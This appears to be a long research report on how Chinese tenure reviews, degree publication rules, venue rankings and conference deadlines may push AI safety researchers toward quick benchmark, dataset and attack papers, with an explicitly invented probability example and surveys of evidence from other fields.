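The main objection to regular reviews is that they would extend the short-term pressure of the first contract over a whole career. The Tongji professor told Sun that if staff had to produce a set number of papers and projects in six years, some would choose quick topics and give up slower, riskier ones. Guo makes the same argument and cites the American Association of University Professors. The association accepts that universities may evaluate tenured staff, but warns that frequent formal reviews can tempt them away from riskier research that could be more valuable. It also holds that academics should not have to prove every few years that they deserve to stay. In *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Futao Huang of Hiroshima University says the reforms could encourage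 short-term publishing, depending on the criteria.

If Lin won tenure at Tongji at 37 and worked until 63, he would go through eight more reviews, four full and four interim. He would have had five full reviews under the earlier system of one every five years, so the extra pressure would come from the interim ones. Little may change if those are conversations about how his work is going, but if his department expects new papers each time, he will plan in three-year blocks until he retires.

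Chau describes a 2026 study that partly favours the reformers. It found that when universities began to review their tenured finance academics, those academics wrote 21% more working papers, and several measures of quality held steady or improved. That counts against the claim that reviews simply make research worse. But the universities later hired assistant professors with weaker records, and their active tenured researchers became more likely to leave. The academics may also have moved to questions they could answer sooner, which these measures would not detect.

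Other universities may follow Tongji. The tenured professor from eastern China told Sun that a formal rule at such a prominent university would be easy to copy, and Chau expects poorer universities to find it harder to justify stronger guarantees. But an academic who spoke anonymously to Times Higher Education thought the policy might not outlast Tongji's current president. As of late August, Tongji had not confirmed its criteria or whether the reviews would cover research, teaching or both.

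## What must students publish, and how do conference deadlines pace them?

Lin's students have deadlines too. A master's student has two or three years, and a doctoral student usually four or five, to finish a thesis and often to publish papers. Many colleges post their publication rules online. Supervisors and employers may expect more than the rules require, but they seldom put those expectations in writing.

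### Written degree rules

Zhejiang University of Technology is outside the Double First-Class programme. Its computing college (2025) sorts publications into six classes. The first contains all CCF A venues, *Science*, *Nature* and the university's own list of favoured journals. CCF B venues are in the second class and CCF C venues are in the third. After the thesis passes review, a student on the academic track can qualify for a doctorate with two papers from the top four classes, including one from the first. Three papers also suffice if at least two are in journals from the top three classes. The student can also qualify with one journal paper and two other achievements, such as a major prize and a patent in commercial use. A master's student can qualify with one paper from the top five classes, or with a patent, prize, book or technical standard.

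The college puts workshop papers from CCF A and B conferences in its fourth class. A master's student there could therefore meet the publication requirement for a degree with a paper at a NeurIPS safety workshop, even though the workshop itself has no CCF grade.

A more prestigious university may ask for more. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) has its own A, B and C grades, which combine the CCF's with journal rankings and some additions. Under USTC's rules for information and intelligence students, in force since 1 May 2026, a doctoral student needs one of these combinations:

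- one A and one B
- three Bs
- two Bs and two Cs
- one B and three Cs

Under the 2020 edition, one A paper, two B papers, or one B and two C papers had been enough. Patents, prizes and standards can replace some papers. USTC lowers a paper by one grade if it appears in Findings, where natural language processing conferences publish sound papers they did not accept for the main programme. Master's students need one paper or an equivalent.

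Some colleges also require a journal paper. In 2020, Harbin Institute of Technology required one indexed journal paper plus one A paper, two B papers, or one B and two C papers. In the 2025 computing rules at Changchun University of Science and Technology, two of the routes to an academic doctorate include a paper in an SCI journal ranked at least mid-tier. That college also puts CCF B conference papers in its lowest class, so an EMNLP paper would count for much less there than at USTC, which rates EMNLP as an A.

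Universities have denied students degrees under these rules. Huanqiu's *清华校长的这席话,刷屏了!* reports that Chai Lijie sued Shanghai University in 2019 after it rejected Chai's application for a doctoral degree because Chai had published too few papers. The court found the refusal unlawful because a college secretary had sent it over WeChat and no degree committee had considered the case.

The venue lists at Peking University and Tsinghua, China's two most famous universities, don't set the number of papers students must publish, though another university document could. Peking University's intelligence discipline accepts the CCF's A and B venues and adds seven journals and two conferences, mostly in speech, brain science and psychology. Tsinghua's 2019 list covers ten fields of computing, and its degree committee called the list an important but not the only basis for judging students' results.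 The committee put ICLR in its top grade seven years before the CCF did.

### Tsinghua drops the number

In April 2019, Tsinghua announced that doctoral students would no longer have to publish to graduate, as Sixth Tone's *Tsinghua University Scraps Publication Requirement for PhDs* reported. Their results would instead have to meet the standards of their field. Each programme would write its own standard, according to SHINE's *China's Tsinghua University stipulates more ways for doctoral degree*. Tsinghua put this into its doctoral regulation, which applies to students who started in 2019 or later.

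Yang (2025) reports in *“唯论文”如何破？清华给出答案* that 36 degree committees wrote 41 such standards within three months in 2020. Nobody in that year's graduating class missed a thesis defence for having too few papers. Yang gives no figure for earlier years, so it is hard to tell how many students the old rule had held back.

In computing, the venue still matters. Before the defence, doctoral students present a full draft of the thesis to a panel, along with any related results. On the form for students graduating in December 2026, the first acceptable results are papers in venues from the A section of Tsinghua's list. A paper from the B section qualifies if it won a best-paper award, and other papers qualify if they have had considerable influence. Students can also present influential open data, software or benchmark tools, or an important security vulnerability they have found. Safety research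 commonly produces all of these, and they can count without a paper. A student with only a thesis can proceed if the supervisor vouches for its originality.

The 2019 decision therefore removed a fixed requirement and gave supervisors more discretion. A student whose supervisor believes in a slow project can now graduate on the thesis, but one whose supervisor wants two A papers may be no better off than before. Yang Fan, a vice-dean of Tsinghua's graduate school, told the newspaper that supervisors' standards became more demanding after the change. He approved, because he thought they now asked for more original work.

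### Practical results under the Academic Degrees Law

The Academic Degrees Law, which the national legislature passed in April 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. It separates research-focused academic degrees from practice-focused professional degrees. Wang Zhanjun explains in a commentary on the law that academic students still defend a thesis, while professional students may defend a practical result instead.

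More than 60 people had earned doctorates in this way by July 2026, according to Li and Wei (2026), in *不用写论文也能拿学位，Nature关注中国首批“实践博士”的硬核突围*. One of them, Cui Guangzhang of Zhejiang University, built a platform that coordinates different kinds of processors to train and run AI models. He submitted a 180-page account of the product, with sales contracts to prove that customers used it. In Jiangsu province, China Education Daily (2026) counted 19 master's and doctoral students at six universities who had passed on practical results. These small numbers may grow. In October 2026, a national degree official publicly explained new guidance on such applications, and universities received many questions, according to *博士评审打破论文“硬门槛”* (2026).

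The Chinese word *lunwen* can mean either a thesis or a paper, so headlines about doctorates "without *lunwen*" can suggest a bigger change than the law made. At Zhejiang University of Technology, a professional doctoral student who submits a practical result must still publish at least one paper and have one other achievement, such as a patent or a standard.

The same college made its academic doctorate harder to earn when it rewrote its rules to cite the law. One first-class paper used to be enough, but a student taking that route now needs a second paper. The college also dropped an option that let professional master's students qualify by releasing and maintaining good open-source software. The law's division of degrees required neither change. A student who built a safety monitor for a company might benefit from the law, but only on the professional track. The law seems to have done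 little to reduce publication requirements on the academic track, which is meant for future researchers.

### What supervisors and employers want

A supervisor can require more than the college does. One research group at Lanzhou University lists its rules on a page titled *Graduation Requirements*. Doctoral students need either one paper in a CCF A venue or second-tier SCI journal, or three in CCF B venues or ordinary SCI journals. Master's students need one paper in a CCF B venue, an SCI journal, or a conference ranked highly on an Australian list. Doctoral students who have made "significant contributions" may follow the college's requirements instead, which suggests that the group's own are usually stricter. Other groups may ask for less.

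Students who want to continue to a doctorate need their papers accepted months before they graduate. On Beijing Jiaotong University's 2025 application form, doctoral applicants list their published and accepted papers, with space for each one's CCF grade. They must leave out papers that are under review or have been rejected.

Papers can also bring money or an earlier degree. Tongji University (2021) offered students funding to present accepted papers at listed conferences abroad, and the amount depended on the conference's grade. Harbin Engineering University (2021) let doctoral students who met its other requirements defend early if they had two CCF A papers, one A and two Bs, or four Bs. It is less clear how heavily papers count toward general scholarships.

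The employers that agreed to favour WAICA's student authors used a CCF-A paper as their standard, so they probably already gave such papers some weight, at least for research jobs. But a company hiring an engineer may care more about an internship or working code.

### A year of deadlines

The table gives the deadlines for full papers from SJTU's list. The waiting times are approximate and based on the conferences' usual timetables in recent years.

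| Conference | Deadline | Usual wait for a decision | Next chance after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | 5 January 2026 | 3 months | NeurIPS or EMNLP in May |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 3 months | NeurIPS in May |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 4–5 months | ICLR in September, if the decision comes in time |
| EMNLP 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 3 months | ICLR in September |
| AAAI 2027 | 28 July 2026 | 3–4 months | ACL or ICML in January |
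| ICLR 2027 | September 2026 | 4 months | ICML in January |

Security conferences fill some of the gaps between other conferences' deadlines. According to UPC, NDSS had a deadline on 6 August 2025 and IEEE S&P had one on 6 November 2025.

Conferences generally forbid submitting the same paper to two of them at once, so authors submit a rejected paper to the next one. ICML usually announces its decisions around the end of April, about a week before the 2026 NeurIPS deadline. ICLR's decisions come in late January, just before ICML's deadline. Authors who want to meet every deadline have to start revising before they know whether their paper was rejected. A week is enough to rewrite an introduction or add a small experiment, but not to repeat a long study that reviewers found unconvincing.

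Journals take submissions all year but don't promise a decision by a particular date. Review often takes several months, and revisions can stretch it beyond a year. However, a journal may let authors correct a problem and return to the same reviewers, whereas a paper rejected by one conference usually gets new reviewers at the next. This uncertain timing is hardest on students whose colleges require a journal paper. Under its 2021 rules, Changchun University of Science and Technology did not count a paper until it was published, even if the student had a letter of acceptance.

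### How many attempts a student gets

Suppose Mei joins Lin's group in September 2026 and submits her first paper to NeurIPS in May 2027. If reviewers keep rejecting it, she can resubmit it to ICLR that September and to ICML the following January. She gets three attempts a year, or two if the NeurIPS decision comes too late for ICLR.

| Course | Graduation | Attempts with a decision before graduation |
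|---|---|---|
| Two-year master's | June 2028 | 2–3 |
| Three-year master's | June 2029 | 4–6 |
| Four-year doctorate | June 2030 | 6–9 |
| Five-year doctorate | June 2031 | 8–12 |

These figures are for a single paper that is always ready to resubmit. A doctoral student who needs several papers can have more than one under review at once, but has to find time to write them all. The table also assumes that Mei has something to submit after eight months, while she is still taking courses. If her first paper takes another year, a two-year master's leaves her only one attempt at these three conferences, in May 2028, and the result would come after she was due to graduate.

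If she applied for a doctorate in December 2027, in the second year of a two-year master's, she would have a decision only on her NeurIPS submission. If NeurIPS rejected it, she would have no paper to list on a form like Beijing Jiaotong's, even if ICLR accepted the same work a month later.

Doctoral students have more time. Tsinghua sets a normal length of three to four years for those who enter through ordinary admissions, and four to five for those who come straight from a bachelor's degree or combine a master's with a doctorate. Its computing department allows the first group up to six years and the second up to seven. A delayed doctoral student may therefore graduate a year later rather than lose the degree, but could also lose a job offer.

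### Why supervisors need students' papers

Lin relies on his students for many of the papers he needs, and degree rules make it easy for one paper to help both him and a student like Mei. Changchun and Zhejiang University of Technology generally count a student listed second, behind the supervisor, as the first author. USTC ignores the supervisor's name when deciding who is first author.

Lin's four-year study of honesty training would take up most of Mei's doctorate and might produce only one paper. Under USTC's 2020 rule, she could have graduated with that paper if NeurIPS had accepted it. Under the 2026 rule, she would need at least one more result, so Lin would have to divide the study into stages or give her a second project. USTC makes exceptions for major results, but the supervisor has to apply and at least five internationally known experts have to write in support.

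Harbin Institute of Technology's 2020 rules have a more practical exception, which lets a student graduate without the usual papers if the thesis is strong and specialists recognise the progress. The rules also encourage supervisors to put several generations of students on one difficult problem. This would suit Lin's study, because Mei could finish her part and leave the next one to a new student. She would still depend on a committee's judgement, so a cautious student might prefer to publish papers.

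Some testimony from the humanities suggests that publication rules shorten projects. Qi Xuemin, a former vice-dean at Tsinghua, told Yang that doctoral students who had to publish two or three papers often spent two or three years on them. That left about a year for the thesis, so most chose a topic they could manage in that time. The conflict between papers and thesis is probably milder in computing, where experiments are quicker and a thesis can often reuse the papers.

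Sharing credit is harder between students. If two students are joint first authors of a paper, USTC lets only one use it toward a degree. The supervisor and all the joint authors must agree in writing and state how much each contributed. If a student applies with an accepted but unpublished paper, the order of authors may not change before publication, and USTC can revoke the degree if it does. The committee evidently expected disputes, though the rules don't show how often they happen. Lin could avoid a dispute by splitting a large project into two papers, each with its own first author, even if the work would make more sense as one.

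## Why might these rules favour benchmark, dataset and attack papers?

Lin and Mei both need a certain number of credited papers by a fixed date. The more that depends on meeting this requirement, the more reason they have to choose projects they can probably finish and publish in time. The incentive argument is that benchmark, dataset and attack papers are more likely to be finished and published in time than most other safety research, so people under pressure write more of them.

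Economists argue more generally that when an employer rewards the parts of a job that are easy to measure, people put less effort into the rest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on incentives in AI research and peer review, traces this argument to work by Holmstrom and Milgrom in 1991. A department can easily count Lin's papers, but it would struggle to measure whether any of them made an AI system safer.

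### What makes a project a safe choice

Someone with a deadline has reason to prefer a project that:

- finishes quickly, which leaves time to resubmit the paper if reviewers reject it
- produces a clear number, such as a success rate, that reviewers can understand at once
- needs little computing power, because a new group may have only a few graphics processors
- divides among students, several of whom may need to be first authors
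- suits an existing call for papers at a venue that earns credit

The table rates six types of safety work on these features. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have recorded the time and cost of enough safety projects to measure them.

| Type of work | Quick | Clear number | Little computing | Easy to divide | Existing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
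| Dataset | Sometimes | Sometimes | To collect, but not always to test | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | Often | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Theory | Unpredictable | Seldom | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| Long training experiment | No | Yes | No | In stages | Yes |
| Replication | Often | Yes | Depends on the original | Yes | Partly |

Benchmarks do well on all five. In the earlier medical example, the chatbots already exist, so the group pays for 40,000 answers but doesn't have to train anything. One student can write the questions about drug doses while another covers pregnancy. The results are probably publishable whether the chatbots turn out to be dangerous or merely uneven. They would be dull if every chatbot scored 99%, but the group can check for that in the first week with fifty trial questions.

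Attack papers have similar advantages. Researchers can usually test an attack on someone else's model, and students can divide the models or the types of harmful output among themselves. One working attack may be enough for a paper, but a defence is harder to publish because it has to hold up against many attacks, and a reviewer can always ask for a test against another. People who need papers soon therefore have a reason to work on attacks rather than defences.

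However, attacks expose real faults. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose on 70% of attempts, its developer needs to know, whatever the researchers' motives. Incentives that produce more attack papers could make AI systems safer, at least until developers have more reports of similar faults than they can use. The argument about incentives is only that researchers would produce a different mix of work under different rules.

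Datasets fit the argument less well, because good ones are often slow and expensive to make. If three doctors each compare 5,000 pairs of answers and spend two minutes on each pair, they will need 500 hours in total. The group also has to recruit the doctors, write instructions and settle disagreements. A group in a hurry could have a language model generate and judge the answers, which might take only days. Pressure to publish may therefore affect how researchers make a dataset more than whether they make one.

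The slower types of work have different weaknesses. A long training experiment, such as Lin's four-year study of honesty, takes time and computing power, though it can produce convincing numbers. Theory needs hardly any computing power, and a good idea can become a paper within weeks. But Lin can't know whether a proof will take a month or two years, and he can't easily give half of it to Mei.

Replication is a useful test of the argument because it has most of the features of a safe project: the method already exists, the original result gives a number to compare with, and students can each check a different claim. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* reports that a University of Amsterdam course built its curriculum around the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited such studies since 2018. Yet the challenge's organisers found it hard to get researchers to put serious effort into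 replication, because the field rewards novelty. This suggests that a quick, inexpensive project must also earn credit to be attractive.

### What the conferences invite

Conferences decide which kinds of paper can earn credit. In 2021, NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because such work often did not fit the usual format of a paper about a new algorithm. Submissions to the track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS reported in a later review that 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

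NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track for 2026. The call covers benchmarks, datasets, audits and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Papers don't have to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. The deadline and decision date were the same as for the main track.

NeurIPS (2026) confirms in its FAQ for authors that these papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers. A department that credits NeurIPS papers by the conference's grade would therefore probably give a benchmark the same A as a new algorithm or theorem. It could write an exception for the track, but the copies of the CCF list described earlier grade conferences as a whole.

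The track does not seem easier to get into than the main track. In 2024, it accepted 25.3% of submissions and the main track accepted 25.8%. In 2025, the chairs noticed that dataset papers received higher scores on average, partly because they less often had fundamental technical errors. The chairs responded by having senior reviewers rank the papers against each other, so higher scores did not necessarily lead to more acceptances. The main attraction for Lin may be that a dataset is less likely than a proof to fail at the last moment because a reviewer finds an error.

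NeurIPS has also made submitting more work. Authors must host new datasets on a suitable public site and describe them in a standard machine-readable format. In 2026 they also had to document details such as how they collected the data and what biases it might have. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) warned that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without this information. These demands are probably more a nuisance than a deterrent. In a survey of 851 authors from the 2025 track, 82% said hosting had gone smoothly and 16% reported difficulties, often with very large files.

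The new rules on content may matter more. NeurIPS says that releasing a large collection of data is no longer enough, and that authors must say what claims the data can support. A training dataset is eligible only if authors show that it improves results, for example on robustness or alignment, which usually means training models on it. The track also welcomes papers that find faults in existing benchmarks, so a researcher could now earn the same credit for showing that existing safety benchmarks are misleading as for creating a new one. Since many Chinese universities reward whatever the listed conferences accept, a change like this could affect their researchers even if the universities keep their own rules the same.

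NeurIPS also accepts theory, which is evidence that top venues don't reward only quick experiments. In 2026, authors in the main track had to choose a type for their paper, and theory was one of the options. NeurIPS (2026) gave several examples, including a 2021 paper by Bubeck and Sellke, who proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all. Smoothness matters for robustness because it limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output. Authors could also submit a negative result or a highly novel idea that one paper can't fully test, but NeurIPS set a high bar for the significance and originality of both, so they are risky for someone who needs an acceptance by a particular date.

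NeurIPS introduced an official track for replications in 2026. Under its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, and it does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. TMLR is missing from the copy of the CCF's AI section described earlier, so Mei could replicate an alignment result, present it at a grade A conference and receive no CCF credit. She would do better to replicate an evaluation, because she could submit that to the Evaluations and Datasets Track.

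These calls apply to authors everywhere, so they can't by themselves explain why Chinese researchers would behave differently. Chinese rules may add pressure to get several papers accepted within a short time.

### An invented example

The following example shows how much the required number of papers can matter. All its details are invented. Mei has 24 months and a conference deadline every four months, so she has six deadlines. Decisions are immediate and independent of one another, and she resubmits each rejected paper at every later deadline until a conference accepts it. She works on one project at a time and can choose between two plans:

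- four-month projects, each with a 25% chance of acceptance per attempt
- twelve-month projects, each with a 35% chance per attempt

The 25% is close to NeurIPS's acceptance rate. The 35% is a guess that allows for a year's work producing a stronger paper.

With four-month projects, Mei finishes a new paper for every deadline. She can submit the first up to six times, the second up to five, and so on, for a total of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 possible attempts. The chance that all 21 fail is 0.75²¹, or about 0.0024, so her chance of at least one acceptance is about 99.8%.

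With twelve-month projects, she finishes one paper at month 12 and another at month 24. She can submit the first paper four times and the second once. The chance that all five submissions fail is 0.65⁵, or about 0.116, so her chance of at least one acceptance is about 88%.

If she needs two papers, both papers on the slow plan must succeed. The earlier one has a chance of 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 0.82, and the later one has a chance of 0.35. The chance that both succeed is 0.82 × 0.35, or about 0.29.

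On the quick plan, she falls short if she gets fewer than two acceptances. A paper with *n* attempts fails every time with probability 0.75ⁿ, and the chance that all six papers fail is about 0.0024. The chance of exactly one acceptance is about 0.030, found by multiplying each paper's chance of success by the chance that the other five all fail, then adding the six results. Her chance of at least two acceptances is therefore 1 − 0.0024 − 0.030, or about 97%.

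| Papers needed | Four-month projects | Twelve-month projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 29% |
| 3 | 83% | 0% |

If Mei needs one paper, she will probably graduate on the slow plan, although a cautious student might still dislike its one-in-nine chance of failure. If she needs two, she will probably fall short on the slow plan, even though each submission is more likely to be accepted than one from a short project. Requiring two papers therefore gives her a much stronger reason to choose short projects than requiring one.

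USTC made roughly this change in 2026, when one grade A paper stopped being enough for a doctorate. Its students have more than 24 months, so the effect on them is probably smaller than in the example.

Mei could also combine the plans. If she completed three short projects in the first year and a long one in the second, her chance of at least two acceptances would be about 90%, slightly below the 97% for short projects alone. But the long paper would get only one attempt before her time ran out. If she did the long project first, it would get four attempts, but her chance of at least two acceptances would fall to 74%. A careful student would therefore do the short projects first and start the ambitious one once she had some papers.

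### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each row gives the chance of at least one acceptance and the chance of at least two, first for the quick plan and then for the slow one.

| Assumption | At least one: quick / slow | At least two: quick / slow |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99.8% / 88% | 97% / 29% |
| Each decision takes almost four months | 99% / 73% | 88% / 0% |
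| Every conference gives a paper the same verdict | 82% / 58% | 47% / 12% |
| Long projects have a 50% chance per attempt | 99.8% / 97% | 97% / 47% |
| Long projects take eight months | 99.8% / 98% | 97% / 76% |
| Mei has 36 months | over 99.9% / 99% | over 99.9% / 85% |

The least realistic assumption is that conferences decide immediately, since they usually take three to five months. With a delay of almost four months, nothing that Mei submits at month 24 can count. Her second long paper comes too late, so she can't meet a two-paper requirement on the slow plan.

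Real decisions are also not independent. If reviewers at one conference find a serious flaw, reviewers at the next will probably find it too. In the extreme case, where every conference reaches the same verdict on a paper, resubmission is useless and both plans do much worse. The quick plan still leads because Mei has six papers instead of two.

Even if spending a year on each paper doubled the short-project acceptance rate to 50% per attempt, Mei would still be more likely than not to miss a two-paper requirement. Her long papers would need an acceptance rate of about 97% per attempt to give her the same chance of meeting it as the quick plan.

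One extra year makes a much bigger difference, raising her chance of two acceptances on the slow plan from 29% to 85%. A university could therefore encourage longer projects by extending its deadlines without changing the number of papers it requires. For the same reason, a two-paper rule should affect a master's student more than a new professor with a six-year contract.

AI may also help by shortening projects. If coding agents cut a twelve-month project to eight months, the slow plan would have a 76% chance of producing two papers. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns that automation also helps researchers adapt faster to whatever earns rewards. Agents may speed up benchmarks even more than long experiments, some of which have to wait for people or for models that don't exist yet. Researchers could then produce more quick papers, and departments might respond by asking for more.

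The example applies to any short project. A small improvement to a training method or a modest theorem can also take four months. The case for benchmarks, datasets and attacks in particular depends on their ratings on the five features, and those ratings are much less certain than the arithmetic.

### Evidence from other fields

No study seems to have tested the whole argument on AI safety, but research on other fields bears on parts of it.

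In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) used submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009 to examine whether national incentives affect where scientists send their papers. Eleven of those countries introduced government policies to encourage publication during that time. After controlling for university research spending and fixed differences between countries and years, the policies were associated with about 22% more submissions.

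The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) reports that the increase in submissions to *Science* varied by type of incentive: 46% for cash bonuses, 24% for incentives aimed at institutions and 12% for those tied to careers. Only career incentives were associated with more published papers, an increase of 34%. Scientists offered cash apparently submitted many more papers that *Science* rejected.

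Franzoni and colleagues put China in the cash group, so their finding about careers comes from Germany and Spain. They acknowledge that they could not test causality, that other reforms may have happened at the same time, and that they had no data on individuals. The study makes it more plausible that rewards change where scientists submit, but it can't show whether scientists changed their topics.

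Research on grant length is closer to the choice Lin faces. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports people for about five years at a time, usually renews their funding at least once and is lenient at the first review. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is harder to renew after a failure.

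The researchers followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 early-career prize winners funded mainly by the NIH, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more among the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, with 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The keywords on their papers became more novel and changed more from their earlier work.

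This is the best evidence that time and tolerance of failure affect what scientists study. The extra failures support that reading, because a programme that had simply picked future stars should not have produced more failures. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it gave them generous budgets and prestige as well as time. Unlike paper counting, its reviews also gave scientists little reason to publish more, because they could submit only five papers for renewal and published an average of 29 in their first five years.

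In one case in the study, a short deadline put valuable research at risk. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put most of his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results by the end of the grant. The project worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. People who took similar risks and failed are much harder to find, so we can't tell from this case how often such risks are worth taking.

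Researchers may also shift toward quick work without anyone deciding to. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated laboratories that compete to publish. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, a later study that reproduced their results, explains that laboratories that put less effort into each study can test more hypotheses and publish more, but also report more false discoveries. In the model, the most productive laboratories are more likely to produce new ones, which inherit their habits. After many generations, careless laboratories dominate, although none of them set out to cheat.

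Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of studies in the behavioural sciences and found that statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, had not improved despite repeated warnings. This fits the model but doesn't prove selection was the cause. In computing, the equivalent would be a supervisor who wrote benchmarks, won tenure and trained ten students to do the same. Those students might sincerely believe benchmarks were the most useful work they could do, so asking them about their motives would not reveal how the rules had affected them.

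Models that change what laboratories can do or gain give different results. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories put effort into theory so that they could choose more promising hypotheses. Better science could then survive despite the pressure to publish. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the simulated community is more likely to favour laboratories that take risks when success brings a larger reward.

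That last result suggests a problem with grading papers by venue. An outstanding paper at NeurIPS and an adequate one both earn an A, so a department that counts only grades gives no extra credit for taking the risk of attempting the outstanding one. Talent titles may partly make up for this, because panels look at how other researchers have received an applicant's work. Lin therefore has some reason to try for one important result, provided he can also produce enough papers to keep his job.

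Scientists don't respond only to rewards of this kind. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which draws on research in biomedicine and chemistry, found that scientists pass up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, but take more risks than they would if they cared only about citations. Prize winners take more risks than most. Some of Lin's colleagues would probably pursue a difficult alignment problem under almost any rules.

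## Does Chinese safety research lean toward these papers, and what else could explain it?

No published count seems to sort safety papers by type, such as benchmarks, datasets and attacks, and then compare Chinese universities with universities elsewhere. Without one, nobody can say whether Chinese safety research leans toward quick papers more than other countries' safety research does. The existing counts cover how many safety papers Chinese researchers write and on which topics, and they only partly support the incentive argument.

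### Numbers and topics

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It included only work on large models or on AI models for scientific research, and acknowledged that this left out many safety papers about smaller models. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives two newer figures from Concordia's July 2026 report.

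| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to about April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two rows each cover a single month, and a conference deadline can make one month unusually busy, but output has clearly grown several times over. Promotion and degree rules can't explain most of that growth, since universities already had such rules when the count was six a month. More likely, researchers in many fields moved to large language models, and this move also brought more of their safety work within Concordia's definition.

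In 2024 Concordia sorted the papers by topic. Alignment was the most common, and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was much rarer. The other topics were robustness, evaluations and "systemic safety", which includes watermarking and deepfake detection. This ranking doesn't show whether benchmarks and attacks made up most of the work. They might be expected to fall under evaluations and robustness, but an alignment paper may consist mainly of a dataset, and a robustness paper may present a defence.

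The descriptions of individual papers are more helpful. Concordia's 2024 report describes about two dozen. By a rough count, three are benchmarks and four present attacks or tests based on attacks. Two more partly fit: a study of misuse in chemistry that came with a red-teaming benchmark, and a framework for examining the safety of models that use tools. None seems to be mainly a dataset. The rest include several methods for making a model forget what it has learned, two ways of watermarking its output and a study of whether alignment carries over between languages.

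Benchmarks and attacks therefore make up about a third of the list. Concordia chose these papers because it found them notable, so the share among all the papers it collected could be higher or lower. Still, the list shows that Chinese groups also write a fair amount of other safety research. Later issues of Concordia AI's newsletter include such work too. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered papers on superalignment, which concerns systems more capable than people, and *AI Safety in China #23* covered work on safer protein models.

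The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American research data project, uses a much broader definition of safety and goes further back. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO analysts trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles with English titles and abstracts, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of them and authors at American organisations to 30%. These figures are estimates because the model makes mistakes.

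ETO also found that Chinese organisations were less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole. This does not necessarily count against the incentive argument, because the CCF list rewards publication in particular venues whatever the topic, and researchers can find quick projects in any part of AI. Among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, the Chinese share was higher, at 18%, which makes it hard to dismiss Chinese safety papers as filler. However, citation counts may overstate the value of benchmark papers, because later researchers cite the tests they use.

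An older study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), found what may be a Chinese lean toward research on attacks. It used a map that groups papers by how they cite each other, and identified eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which together held just over 15,000 papers. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the United States appeared to lead in every area, while China's robustness research was growing substantially.

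Robustness researchers write many attack papers, but they also write about defences, and a cluster can contain both. Clusters on narrower subjects would make a better test, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If Chinese authors were scarce in clusters on prompt injection or safety benchmarks, that would seriously weaken the simple version of the incentive argument.

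### Three benchmarks after their launch

If credit depends on new papers, we would expect researchers to create benchmarks and then neglect them. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked how well the makers of three Chinese safety benchmarks had maintained them. He did this for *Abandoned?*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

| Benchmark | Makers | Launch | Upkeep by mid-2025 |
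|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking platform | September 2023 | Last new models added in January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | Project page last updated in December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), with an industry alliance | April 2024 | New results every quarter |

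Flames is the only one that a university helped build. Fudan's language processing group developed it with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. Updates to the project page stopped within weeks of the launch, and the public leaderboard still showed the results from that time. This would make sense if the researchers had little to gain from updates.

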